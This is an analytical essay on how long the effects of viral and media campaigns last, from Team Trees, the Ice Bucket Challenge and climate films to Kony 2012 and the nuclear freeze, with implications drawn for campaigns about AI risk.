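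This design showed donors what a small gift achieved, which most causes struggle to do. A $5 gift to Team Trees bought five trees, and the counter went up by five while the donor watched, whereas $5 for ALS research is a tiny part of a budget of millions. The deadline also gave people a reason to donate while their money could still help reach the target. Campaigns to reduce AI risk have no comparable unit to offer donors.

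Once a campaign reaches its target, helping to reach it is no longer a reason to give. Team Trees collected its first $20 million in about eight weeks. Its website stayed open, but in the years since, the total has risen only to roughly $24 million. The Belgian students who read that the job was done were also less willing to do more.

MrBeast and Rober dealt with this by starting again with a new unit and a higher target:

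| Campaign | Launch | What one dollar paid for | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Trees | October 2019 | One tree | $20 million |
| Team Seas | October 2021 | Removal of one pound of rubbish from seas, rivers and beaches | $30 million |
| Team Water | August 2025 | Clean water for one person for a year | $40 million |

All three campaigns reached their targets, so the method has proved more repeatable than the Ice Bucket Challenge, which failed at its second attempt. But the campaigns' growth doesn't mean that donors became more committed, because MrBeast's audience grew faster than the targets. He had about 20 million YouTube subscribers when his fans proposed the tree target, around 70 million at the launch of Team Seas and more than 400 million at the launch of Team Water. Over that period, the target fell from about a dollar per subscriber to about ten cents.

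The cause also changed each time. A fan could have given to all three campaigns because he likes MrBeast's videos, without worrying about forests, oceans or water in between. This helps the creators, who can bring their audience to whatever cause they choose next. A movement that needs people to care about one subject for ten years would have to ask whether its donors will stay interested after the creators move on.

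### Trees planted and trees alive

Another weakness of a tree counter is that it records payments rather than surviving trees. Survival depends on the species, the site, the weather and whether anyone looks after the trees. Banin and colleagues (2023), in *The road to recovery*, combined data from 176 restoration sites in tropical and subtropical Asia. On average, 18% of the saplings had died after one year and 44% after five. Survival varied greatly between sites, and at some sites most of the trees survived.

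If Team Trees' first 20 million trees had died at those average rates, about 16.4 million would have been alive after a year and 11.2 million after five. This is only an illustration, because Team Trees planted on several continents and many of its sites were in North America, where conditions differ.

Planting a huge number of trees at once can make it harder to keep them alive. In November 2019, Turkish volunteers planted 11 million saplings in a single day. A forestry union inspected some of the sites a few months later and said up to 90% of the saplings it saw were dead, because they had been planted at the wrong time of year and without enough water. The government disputed this and said 95% were healthy. The number of saplings planted could not settle the dispute because it didn't measure how many survived.

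There seems to be no published study of how many Team Trees donors later gave to another environmental charity, or whether they became more worried about deforestation. The Arbor Day Foundation could find part of the answer in its own records by checking how many donors from late 2019 gave again in 2020 and 2021. A change in attitudes would be harder to establish because that requires surveys from before and after the campaign.

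## Whether a burst of attention changes opinions for long

Nobody seems to have asked the same people how much they cared about ALS before and after the Ice Bucket Challenge. Researchers have done this for other bursts of attention, including a television film about nuclear war and several films about climate change. These films are the closest precedents for a campaign about AI because they also tried to make people worry about a catastrophe that had not happened.

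### How to measure what is left

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers need to question the same people more than once. They also need a comparison group, like the Britons without social media accounts in the study of the Ice Bucket Challenge.

Say worry about climate change rises from 50% to 62% among people who see a film and from 50% to 52% among everyone else. The effect of the film is then 10 points. A year later the figures are 57% and 54%, so the effect has shrunk to 3 points:

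**share retained = later effect ÷ first effect = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%**

Someone who surveyed only the viewers would have measured a 12-point rise that later shrank to 7 points, and would have reported that 58% of the effect had lasted.

Because viewers choose whether to see a film, the best comparison groups are formed by chance, such as by a coin toss that decides who sees it. Most studies of films don't have a comparison group formed this way.

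### The Day After

In November 1983 the US network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack, focused on Lawrence, Kansas. An estimated audience of more than 100 million watched it, including President Ronald Reagan, according to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023).

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was on people's minds more after the broadcast. They rated their chances of surviving it lower, had less wish to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Polls about government policy had suggested that the film changed little, so its apparent effect depended on which questions were asked.

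Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suspect that the public controversy around the film affected non-viewers too. Other news may have contributed, since in the same week the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva. When a broadcast reaches this many people, it leaves hardly anyone unaffected to serve as a comparison group. Subtracting the non-viewers' change from the viewers' would remove most of the effect of the controversy along with the effect of the other news.

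*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, cites this survey as evidence that a film can make an issue more salient and mobilise people. The survey supports the claim about salience in the short term, but on mobilisation it shows only what people intended to do. Two surveys around a broadcast also can't show how many people were still worried a year later.

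### Worry after the climate films

The 2004 Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows global warming setting off a sudden ice age. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed Americans nationally a week before the film's release and again about three weeks after it, with extra viewers in the second survey. According to his later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were still more worried after he adjusted for demographic and political differences, although this can't fully account for their having chosen to see the film.

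About 10% of Americans saw the film in the cinema. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, concern across the country would have risen by only about 1 point. Leiserowitz ran a third survey after four months to look for long-term effects, but his account gives no figures for how much of the gap remained.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed British filmgoers in Norwich just before and after they saw the same film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and strongly motivated to act, but they also thought extreme events were less likely than they had before the film. They had trouble telling the science from the fiction. A frightening story can apparently make people more anxious about a danger and more doubtful that it is real.

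Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied the effects of Al Gore's 2006 documentary on one sample of ordinary cinemagoers and another of students. Watching the film increased people's knowledge of climate change, their concern about it, and their willingness to reduce greenhouse gases. A month later, though, the students who had said they were willing to act had not necessarily done so.

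National polls suggest that any wider effect of the documentary was hard to sustain. Between June and July 2006, while it was in cinemas, the share of Americans who believed humans were warming the planet rose from 41% to 50%. Two years later, Big Think reported that overall opinion had changed very little since the premiere, although people who already cared felt more strongly. Smith and Leiserowitz report that the share of Americans who said they worried about global warming then dropped 13 points between 2008 and 2010. There was a severe recession in those years, so the drop doesn't prove that the film's effect had worn off, but it does show that a major film and its publicity weren't enough to keep concern from falling.

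### One film, four surveys

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) mixes documentary footage with a story about an old man living alone in a ruined world in 2055 who asks why nobody prevented climate change. *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (Howell, 2014) followed people who saw the film at an Edinburgh cinema. Of the 241 people who filled in questionnaires before and after the screening, 162 answered again ten weeks later and 104 completed the last survey after 15 months.

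One survey statement was "I do as much as I can about climate change/global warming". A film that makes people less complacent should lead fewer of them to agree with this statement, and at first it did. The table covers the people who answered all four surveys.

| When Howell asked | Agreed | Change since before the film | Share of first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film | 66.0% | | |
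| Straight after | 52.0% | −14.0 points | 100% |
| Ten weeks later | 60.2% | −5.8 points | 41% |
| 15 months later | 64.5% | −1.5 points | 11% |

The first drop and the ten-week figure imply a half-life of about eight weeks. News events usually hold people's attention for only a few days, so opinions can outlast a spike in searches. But among about 100 people, 1.5 points is one or two people, and the last figure could easily be zero.

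The result also varies between statements. Agreement that "I can do something" about climate change rose from 89.2% to 94.1% right after the film, but ten weeks later it was 88.4%, so none of the gain remained.

Before the film, 89.1% of Howell's respondents thought it was worth lobbying politicians about climate change, but 15 months later only 79.9% did. The film could have discouraged them, but so could the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, which ended without a binding treaty in December 2009, between the third survey and the fourth. Howell had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen the film, so we can't separate the two effects.

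The audience also had little room to become more concerned, since 86.5% were already very concerned about climate change before the film. Howell suggests that a film like this might do more for people who are less engaged, but they are also less likely to go and see it.

### From worry to behaviour

At ten weeks, twenty of the Edinburgh viewers said the film had led them to plan their 2009 holidays without flying. Nine flew anyway, and Howell calculated that about ten would have flown if the intention had made no difference. Viewers who had decided, for other reasons, not to fly were more likely to keep to their plans.

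Asking people whether a campaign changed their behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because their memories change too. More viewers credited the film with habits such as buying local food after 15 months than at ten weeks. For many of these habits, at least half of the people who credited the film had earlier said they were doing them for some other reason. A charity that surveys its supporters a year later could therefore find an effect that seems to grow with time, even if the campaign never had one.

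Purchases are harder to misremember. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) used data on 12,902 sales of carbon offsets by Carbonfund, a US non-profit. A carbon offset is a payment towards projects, such as renewable energy or reforestation, meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. The average purchase was about $100 and typically covered a year.

Jacobsen compared sales of voluntary carbon offsets within ten miles of the 1,389 US zip codes where cinemas showed *An Inconvenient Truth* with sales further away, before and after the film's release. In the first two months, sales rose about 50% more in the nearby areas. The evidence of an effect was weaker in the third and fourth months, and by the fifth the effect was close to zero.

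A year after the film's release, when the first offsets were running out, Jacobsen found no second rise in purchases. He concludes that people who bought an offset because of the film did not buy another. Carbonfund emailed them often but did not send a specific reminder that the year was up, and such a reminder might have made a difference.

That conclusion is a little too firm, because the 50% rise amounted to only 182 extra purchases, worth $16,150. If 24% of those buyers had renewed, the usual rate for new online donors to charities, they would have added about 44 purchases in two months. That is a 5% rise on the roughly 900 that nearby areas bought in an average two-month period. A comparison with distant areas couldn't have detected a rise that small, because they bought only about 120, a number that would vary by around 9% by chance alone. The sales suggest that most buyers didn't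 come back, but they can't show whether 5% or 30% did.

### Opinion pieces and doorstep conversations

Some experiments have found changes that fade more slowly. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) surveyed 3,571 people recruited through an online marketplace. Most were randomly assigned to read one of five real newspaper opinion pieces first, and the rest read nothing. The pieces argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax. The Cato Institute, which is also libertarian, employed two of the researchers and paid the participants, but it let the researchers publish whatever they found.

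Reading an op-ed took two to four minutes and moved opinion on its subject by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. When half of the people who read nothing agreed with an op-ed, about 70% of its readers did. Democrats moved less than Republicans, but in the same direction.

When the researchers asked the same questions ten days later, without showing the pieces again, about half of the effect was left. After 30 days, it was still about half. If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have remained.

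Coppock and colleagues suggest that reading an article brings certain arguments to the front of people's minds, which wears off in days, and gives them information, which stays. Alternatively, some readers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted while the article was fresh in their minds. That would also produce a quick fall and then a plateau, but it would mean that the first effect was smaller than it looked.

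When the experiment was repeated with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, policy scholars and other professionals, the average effect was smaller, at 0.28 standard deviations. But it suggests that a campaign can also persuade people who work close to politics.

Unlike participants in an experiment, ordinary readers aren't paid to finish an article. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful opinion piece reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changed the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion would shift by 0.02 percentage points.

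Conversations can also have effects that last for months, although the best-known evidence for this was once a fraudulent study. It reported lasting effects from doorstep conversations about same-sex marriage, and *Science* retracted it in 2015. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016) describes a later experiment on a different subject by two of the researchers who helped uncover the fraud.

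Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, sent 56 canvassers to 501 voters in South Florida and randomly assigned each voter to one of two conversations. In one, lasting about ten minutes, canvassers talked with voters about transgender people and encouraged them to see things from another person's point of view, for example by recalling a time when others had judged them for being different. The other was about recycling (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016). Both groups had opened the door to a canvasser, so they differed only in the subject discussed. Three months later, voters in the first group were still more accepting of transgender people, whether or not their canvasser was transgender.

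Having these conversations with a million people, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours, not counting travel between houses. The method also suited its original subject better than it would suit AI risk, because almost everyone has felt judged but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

### Rain on Earth Day

The longest follow-up covers the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, when more than 20 million Americans joined clean-ups, marches and teach-ins. Towns where people already cared about the environment probably held bigger events, so if those towns were greener 20 years later, the events might not have been the cause.

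Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, used the weather to avoid this problem. Rain presumably kept some people at home and cut some events short, but a town's views on pollution don't affect whether it rains on a particular Wednesday. If places that got more rain that day later cared less about the environment, the disrupted events are a likely reason.

One study compared local rainfall on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, with answers to the General Social Survey, a national survey, from 1977 to 1993. People in places that had more rain that day were more opposed to government spending on the environment. The effect was clearest among those who had been under 20 in 1970, which makes sense because about 10,000 high schools and 2,000 colleges took part. For them, one standard deviation more rain went with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition, roughly the difference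 between 50% and 53% of people holding a view. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference.

This result measures the benefit of a dry Earth Day over a wet one. Wet towns still held events and saw the national coverage, so it leaves out any effect Earth Day had on the country as a whole.

Rain tends to fall over whole regions, and much of it that day fell on the north-east and the northern plains, so the data contain far fewer independent tests than counties. Hungerman and Moorthy also report that places with more rain that day had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies with congenital abnormalities over the following decades. It is hard to attribute so much to one day's rain, and a hidden difference between regions could produce all three results.

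They attribute this to Earth Day changing communities as well as minds. In Albion, Michigan, volunteers cleaned up a stretch of river that became a park, and the city set up a recycling centre. The student who led the clean-up spent his career in environmental work. Hungerman and Moorthy present all this as evidence against Downs's account of fading interest in the environment. But the pollution polls of the 1970s suggest that attention can fade while concern lasts, so both accounts could be right.

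### Gone in a week

The effects of campaign advertising can disappear quickly. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with the Texas governor's re-election campaign in early 2006. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio ads, and the researchers randomly chose when the ads would start in each media market and how many would run, while a telephone poll tracked opinion.

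J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, puts the effect of the heaviest television advertising at about 5 percentage points. The effect disappeared within a week of the last advertisement. A week of advertising at that level cost about $3 million and would have won over some 700,000 voters in an electorate of 14 million, at less than $5 each. That is cheap just before an election, but a campaign facing a vote eighteen months away would have to keep advertising until then, at a cost of more than $230 million.

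### What the lasting cases have in common

| What people experienced | What researchers measured | Last follow-up | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements for a governor | Support for the governor | Weeks | Nothing measurable after one week |
| Newspaper opinion piece | Views on one policy | 30 days | About half |
| Ten-minute doorstep conversation | Acceptance of transgender people | 3 months | A clear effect |
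| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Purchases of carbon offsets | About a year | Nothing measurable |
| *The Age of Stupid* | Feeling that one does enough | 15 months | About a tenth, possibly nothing |
| Dry weather on Earth Day | Support for environmental spending | 10 to 20 years | A small difference |

The results differ partly because the studies followed people for different lengths of time. After ten weeks, Howell's viewers retained 41% of the film's initial effect, not much less than the half that newspaper readers retained after a month. If Coppock and colleagues had surveyed their readers again after 15 months, the effect of the opinion pieces might have proved as short-lived as the film's.

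Behaviour that people must repeat should fade faster than opinions. A person who has changed her mind about a flat tax can keep the new opinion without doing anything, but buying a second carbon offset takes another decision and another $100. This is a problem for a campaign that wants people to keep calling their representatives.

New information is another likely reason. An opinion piece may contain arguments that are new to its readers, but an advertisement for a sitting governor mostly reminds voters of someone they already know. Rival candidates also have reason to counter the advertisement's effect, whereas hardly anyone went door to door in Florida afterward to argue the other side. None of these experiments varied one factor while holding the others constant, so the factors' relative importance is a guess.

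Repetition can make up for a weak message. After *The Sun*, a British tabloid hostile to the European Union, printed false stories in 1989 about the deaths of Liverpool football fans, people in the surrounding county of Merseyside began a boycott that continues today. *Tabloid media campaigns and public opinion* compares attitudes to the EU there with those in other northern English counties over more than 30 years, and concludes that sustained newspaper campaigns have a long-term influence on opinion. Readers elsewhere had seen the same message for decades, unlike the audience of a viral video.

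Frightening people without giving them anything useful to do is probably a poor way to create a lasting effect. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, stresses that people need to believe they can do something worthwhile about a problem. The film *The Day After* left Americans feeling less able to prevent a nuclear war. Earth Day, by contrast, asked them to pick up litter, and some towns still had a park or a recycling centre long afterwards.

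### How a viral challenge differs

A film has an hour and a half to explain how one event leads to another. Ice Bucket videos lasted about a minute, and many never mentioned ALS. If lasting changes in opinion depend on new information, a challenge should produce fewer of them per viewer than even the films did.

The Ice Bucket Challenge also had little room to change people's opinions of ALS, because hardly anyone thought the disease was harmless. At most, it could persuade them to treat ALS as a higher priority. By contrast, many people have not yet decided how dangerous AI is, so a good explanation could still persuade them. However, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Americans in 1983 could connect a nuclear attack with pictures of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

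A challenge also has advantages over a film. Nominations reach people who would never buy a ticket for a film about climate change, and whose concern may therefore have more room to grow. Participants also state their support in front of their friends, which film audiences don't have to do. None of these researchers studied whether this would make an opinion last longer.

Even a small lasting effect could matter if a campaign reaches enough people. If a viral video reached 100 million people and permanently changed the minds of one in 500, it would win over 200,000. Canvassers who persuaded one person in ten would need two million conversations to match that. But in a country of 340 million people, national opinion would move by less than 0.1 percentage points, far too little for any ordinary poll to detect.

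## How attention becomes law and lasting organisation

A campaign that hardly moves national opinion can still change policy if legislators act while people are paying attention. They rarely have enough time, because a bill can take years to pass and most attention spikes end within weeks.

### Having a proposal ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about US health and transport policy to explain how some proposals become law. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Officials start to regard some condition as a problem, often after a disaster or an alarming new statistic. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants one. Meanwhile, an election or a change in the public mood alters what politicians are willing to support. A proposal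 has a real chance only when a recognised problem, an available proposal and political support coincide. Kingdon called these moments policy windows, and they usually close quickly.

Suppose a train carrying chemicals derails and poisons a town's water. A senator can introduce a bill on train brakes within days if an engineer named Ruth has already spent four years refining it. If she starts drafting only after the derailment, reporters may have stopped covering the accident by the time she finishes.

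Some policy windows open on a known date, such as when a programme is about to expire and Congress must decide whether to renew it. Others are hard to predict, and people often recognise them only after a law has passed. This makes Kingdon's theory better at explaining laws than at forecasting them.

A campaign that isn't ready when a policy window opens can still make attention last by spending donations on an organisation whose staff will be working when the next one opens. It can also persuade the government to create an agency or a budget, whose employees and beneficiaries will defend it after the public loses interest, much as Downs expected. ALS patients eventually got stronger organisations, federal funding and a law, though the law took seven years.

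### What the ice-bucket money bought

The ALS Association gave researchers about $6 million a year before the challenge and, Sohn reports, about $19 million a year afterwards. In spring 2014 the geneticist John Landers had asked it for $1 million to join Project MinE, an international effort to read the DNA of tens of thousands of people with and without ALS. The Association liked the idea but couldn't afford it until the challenge money arrived a few months later. Landers' team later linked variants of the gene NEK1 to about 3% of ALS cases. Because the Association considered the same proposal before and after the windfall, donors have unusually clear evidence of what their money changed.

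Other claims need more caution. MarketWatch reported that two doctors had questioned whether NEK1 was much of a discovery, since researchers were already interested in the gene and the study showed only an association with ALS. ALS Advocacy's *If You Could Read My Mind, Love* (2018) includes the article with an advocate's comments. In 2015 a team at Johns Hopkins University published a finding about TDP-43, a protein that clumps together in people with ALS, and the lead author called the finding a big breakthrough. A blog post from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine objected that the study built on 20 years of work and had six other funders. But Philip Wong, whose group did the research, told Sohn that the group had been stuck until the challenge paid for RNA sequencing and a graduate student. The challenge money may have mattered a lot because it came at the right moment, even though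 it wasn't the only cause of the result.

The most detailed evaluation came from RTI International, a non-profit research institute. The ALS Association sponsored it, according to Scientific American's *Fed Up with Washington, ALS Advocates Consider ACT UP’s Take-No-Prisoners Approach*. The Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019) calls RTI independent, but in an article on Giving Compass, the Association says it evaluated its own research programme "with help from RTI International".

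RTI found that the Association's annual research funding had risen by 187%. It counted 322 grants to 237 scientists between 2014 and 2018, and credited the money with the discovery of five genes connected to ALS. The Association's sponsorship of RTI's work matters little for the grant counts, which come from records, but more for the survey, in which 84% of respondents said the Association's support had sped up their work quite a bit or very much. Those respondents had received money from the Association and may have hoped for more.

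RTI also reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had invested $415.9 million since the challenge in researchers the Association funded. Half of this was follow-on funding. But NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2018) puts all its spending on ALS from 2014 to 2018 at about $310 million. At least $100 million of the $415.9 million must therefore have supported work that the NIH doesn't classify as ALS research. The Association also chooses promising scientists, many of whom would have won federal grants anyway.

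### The rise in federal research money

Camero (2023), in *A decade later*, credits the challenge with a rise in NIH funding for ALS from $49 million in 2015 to a projected $220 million in 2024. *Focus on Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, from NINDS, the NIH institute that leads on the disease, gives the 2024 figure as $234 million, slightly above the projection. Funding did rise, but the timing doesn't fit the challenge very well.

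According to NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2016), ALS funding rose from $39 million in the 2013 financial year to $48 million in 2014. The 2014 financial year ended in September, only weeks after the challenge peaked. Over the next two years, when memories of the challenge were freshest, funding reached only $52 million. It then jumped to $78 million in 2017, but funding for several other brain diseases was rising too.

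| NIH spending on | 2014 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal dementia | $37 million | $91 million | +146% |
| Alzheimer's disease | $562 million | $1,361 million | +142% |
| **ALS** | **$48 million** | **$78 million** | **+63%** |
| Parkinson's disease | $139 million | $168 million | +21% |
| Multiple sclerosis | $102 million | $111 million | +9% |
| Huntington's disease | $50 million | $47 million | −6% |

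Funding for ALS grew faster than funding for three of these diseases, so the challenge may have helped. But dementia funding grew more than twice as fast without an ice bucket challenge. In 2017, spending on ALS and on frontotemporal dementia each rose by $26 million. The two diseases share some genetic causes and the NIH often counts one project under several diseases, so some of the same grants may account for both increases. The NIH's budget also grew every year from 2016 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. In 2018 the ALS Association welcomed a $3 billion increase in the NIH's budget because it could mean more money for ALS.

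Of the $185 million rise between 2015 and 2024, $114 million came after 2021, the year Congress passed the Accelerating Access to Critical Therapies for ALS Act (ACT for ALS). GAO's *Rare Diseases* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, shows that the act's two largest programmes awarded $75 million in 2024. If the NIH's figure includes all of that money, the act accounts for about two-thirds of the increase since 2021. How much credit the challenge deserves for federal funding therefore depends heavily on how much it helped to pass the act.

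### ACT for ALS

ACT for ALS became law on 23 December 2021, more than seven years after the challenge peaked. It funds research on ALS and similar diseases, and access to experimental drugs for patients who can't join clinical trials. It also set up a partnership between the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

Representatives Jeff Fortenberry and Mike Quigley introduced the first version of the bill in June 2020, according to Les Turner ALS Foundation's *Advocacy Announcement* (2020). The ALS Association had serious concerns because it calculated that the bill would spend up to $450 million over four years on unproven drugs for a fraction of patients, and it wanted much of that money to go to research. In *Strengthened ACT for ALS Act Creates Promising Path for Expanded Access*, the Association endorsed a revised version that authorised $100 million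 for research. By November 2021, 325 representatives and 34 senators supported the bill, according to I AM ALS, the ALS Association and the Muscular Dystrophy Association's *Three Leading ALS Advocacy Organizations Call on Congress* (2021).

Axios' *ALS bill brings hope to Nashville families* (2021) credits patients' families, with support from I AM ALS, a patient-led group that launched in January 2019, after the Ice Bucket Challenge. The group couldn't rely on the public to remember what the challenge was for. When Ipsos (2019) surveyed 1,005 American adults for the group in June 2018, only 39% knew that ALS is always fatal, and just over half didn't know that the challenge had raised money for ALS.

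ALS groups had also won laws before the challenge. Congress waived Medicare's two-year waiting period for ALS patients in 2000 and set up a national registry of cases in 2008. Research on other diseases also suggests that lobbying works without a viral campaign. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* covers 53 diseases over 19 years and finds that advocacy groups changed how federal research money was distributed. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* finds that lobbying by rare-disease groups influences what the NIH funds, but mainly through special grants that make up less than a third of the total.

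The challenge probably still helped a little. Its money advanced some experimental drugs, and patients had more reason to demand early access once there were promising drugs to try. But the law passed mostly because of patients, relatives and their allies in Congress, who might well have succeeded without the challenge.

Les Turner ALS Foundation's *The Case for Reauthorization* (2026) notes that ACT for ALS would expire on 30 September 2026, so campaigners knew well in advance when Congress would need to renew it. They also had reliable allies in Chris Coons and Lisa Murkowski, two of the renewal's sponsors, who chair the Senate's ALS Caucus. The Senate passed the renewal unanimously, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Murkowski celebrate Senate passage of ACT for ALS Reauthorization Act* (2026). Congressman Mike Quigley's *Quigley's Bill Reauthorizing ALS Research Funding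 Signed into Law* (2026) gives 3 November as the date it became law, five weeks after the old act expired. The programmes now run until 2031.

Between 2022 and 2025, federal agencies awarded $276 million under the act, more than twice what the ALS Association received from the challenge. GAO expects about 750 patients to get experimental drugs through these grants and says the full effects are not yet known. More than 31,000 Americans have ALS, so the Association was right that only a fraction would benefit directly. I AM ALS claims credit for a further $313 million in the 2026 federal budget, according to ALS News Today's *ALS research wins big bucks with $313M in new US government funding*.

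### Patients who wanted more pressure

Some patients thought the ALS Association should have used its Ice Bucket Challenge money to push the government much sooner. The Association's *ALS Ice Bucket Challenge Commitments* lists $677,793 for advocacy, all under "FDA Guidance". That is 0.6% of the $115 million raised, and less than a third of the $2.1 million spent on credit card fees. The Association also lobbied from its ordinary budget, so its total advocacy spending was higher.

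In 2018 a group of about 40 patients and carers called Terminally Persistent complained that the Association still held about $104 million in net assets. One member, the navy veteran Matt Bellina, told MarketWatch that most people diagnosed the next day would die before the Association could spend it all. The Association's chief executive replied that nobody could realistically spend $100 million in a year.

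In June 2019 another group planned a protest outside the FDA's headquarters, inspired by the AIDS activists of the 1980s. The group wanted the FDA to speed up three experimental treatments and called for the Association's chief executive to resign, Scientific American reported. Public Health Post's *After ALS Went Viral* repeats the complaint that the Association had failed to press the FDA, but describes the Association's spending as relatively responsible.

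More pressure would not necessarily have helped patients. According to Inside Philanthropy's *A Period of Rapid Change* (2022), an FDA panel voted against Relyvrio, a drug developed partly with ice-bucket money, then reversed itself six months later. Some experts argued that the panel had given in to advocacy groups. The FDA approved the drug, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial found no benefit. NurOwn, one of the treatments the 2019 protesters wanted, missed its main goal in a late-stage trial in 2020.

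### Kony 2012

*Kony 2012* is a half-hour film about Joseph Kony, whose rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, had kidnapped tens of thousands of children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Invisible Children, a US non-profit, put it online on 5 March 2012, and it passed 100 million views within six days. In a Pew survey that month, more than half of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they had heard of it.

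Unlike the Ice Bucket Challenge, the film included a demand on the government. In October 2011, President Obama had sent about 100 military advisers to help African armies find Kony, and Invisible Children wanted viewers to press the government to keep them there. The advisers were there partly because the group and its allies had spent years showing films in schools, organising student clubs and taking young supporters to meet legislators. This work had helped to pass a 2010 law that required a US strategy against the rebels, so the campaign's biggest policy success came before the film.

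The film asked supporters to cover their cities with Kony posters on the night of 20 April, more than six weeks after its release. By then, critics had pointed out that Kony had left Uganda years earlier and had only a few hundred fighters. The campaign had also lost its best-known spokesman, Jason Russell, who directed and narrated the film, after he suffered a public breakdown. In several cities where thousands had signed up online, reporters found a few dozen people or fewer.

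The campaign produced more action in Congress than on the streets. Within weeks, Senator Chris Coons, who later co-sponsored ACT for ALS, and Senator Jim Inhofe introduced a resolution condemning Kony. The Senate passed the nonbinding resolution in August. Obama announced in April that the advisers would stay, and a law he signed in January 2013 let the State Department offer up to $5 million for information leading to Kony's capture. The video made these decisions easier, but the advisers were already in place and the campaign already had supporters in Congress. The advisers withdrew in 2017 with Kony still free, though the US military estimated that he had fewer than 100 fighters left.

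Invisible Children's income fell from about $26 million in the financial year of the video to about $5 million the following year. In December 2014 the organisation announced that it would close most of its US operations. It had built a loyal student network over eight years, but it could not turn the video's much larger audience into members or regular donors.

### The nuclear freeze

Like *The Day After*, the nuclear freeze campaign was about a catastrophe that had not happened. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. People could understand the idea without knowing anything about missiles, and local groups could ask a town meeting or a city council to endorse it.

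The nuclear freeze campaign grew for two years before its peak. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont towns backed the freeze, and in June about a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park. Ten states held referendums on the freeze that autumn. It passed in every one except Arizona and won about 60% of the total vote. These votes were only advisory, but they gave legislators more persuasive evidence of public support than a count of views would have.

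Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. The House of Representatives rejected a version by 204 votes to 202 that August, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then, amendments had weakened it so much that supporters of new weapons could vote for it. The resolution was also not binding, and later that month the House released money for the new MX nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. ABC broadcast *The Day After* three weeks later, after the best chance of winning a vote had passed.

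Polls continued to show around 70% support for the freeze, but far fewer people considered it a priority. Many supporters must have voted for Ronald Reagan in 1984, since he opposed the freeze and won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Donations and news coverage declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group.

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the antinuclear movement, argues that American and European protests pushed Reagan towards negotiation. The timing supports him, since Reagan noticeably softened his tone in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Others credit Gorbachev, Reagan's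 own dislike of nuclear weapons or the pressure that American military spending put on the Soviet Union.

The timing makes a direct effect hard to establish. Arms talks collapsed in November 1983, when the movement was still strong, and succeeded after it had shrunk. But public pressure may have kept Reagan interested in a deal until he had a Soviet partner who wanted one. The campaign's allies in Congress also kept working after its crowds had shrunk. In 1992 Hatfield helped write a law that suspended American nuclear tests, one of Forsberg's demands from twelve years earlier.

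### What each campaign had at its peak

| Campaign | Demand on government | People it could mobilise again | Allies in Congress | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice Bucket Challenge, 2014 | None | 600,000 donors who agreed to further contact | Sympathetic members, but no bill tied to the challenge | $115 million for one charity |
| ACT for ALS, 2020–21 | A drafted bill | Patients and their families | 359 supporters across both houses | A binding law, renewed in 2026 |
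| Kony 2012 | Keep the advisers in place | Student clubs from earlier years | Legislators who had backed the 2010 law | An existing policy continued |
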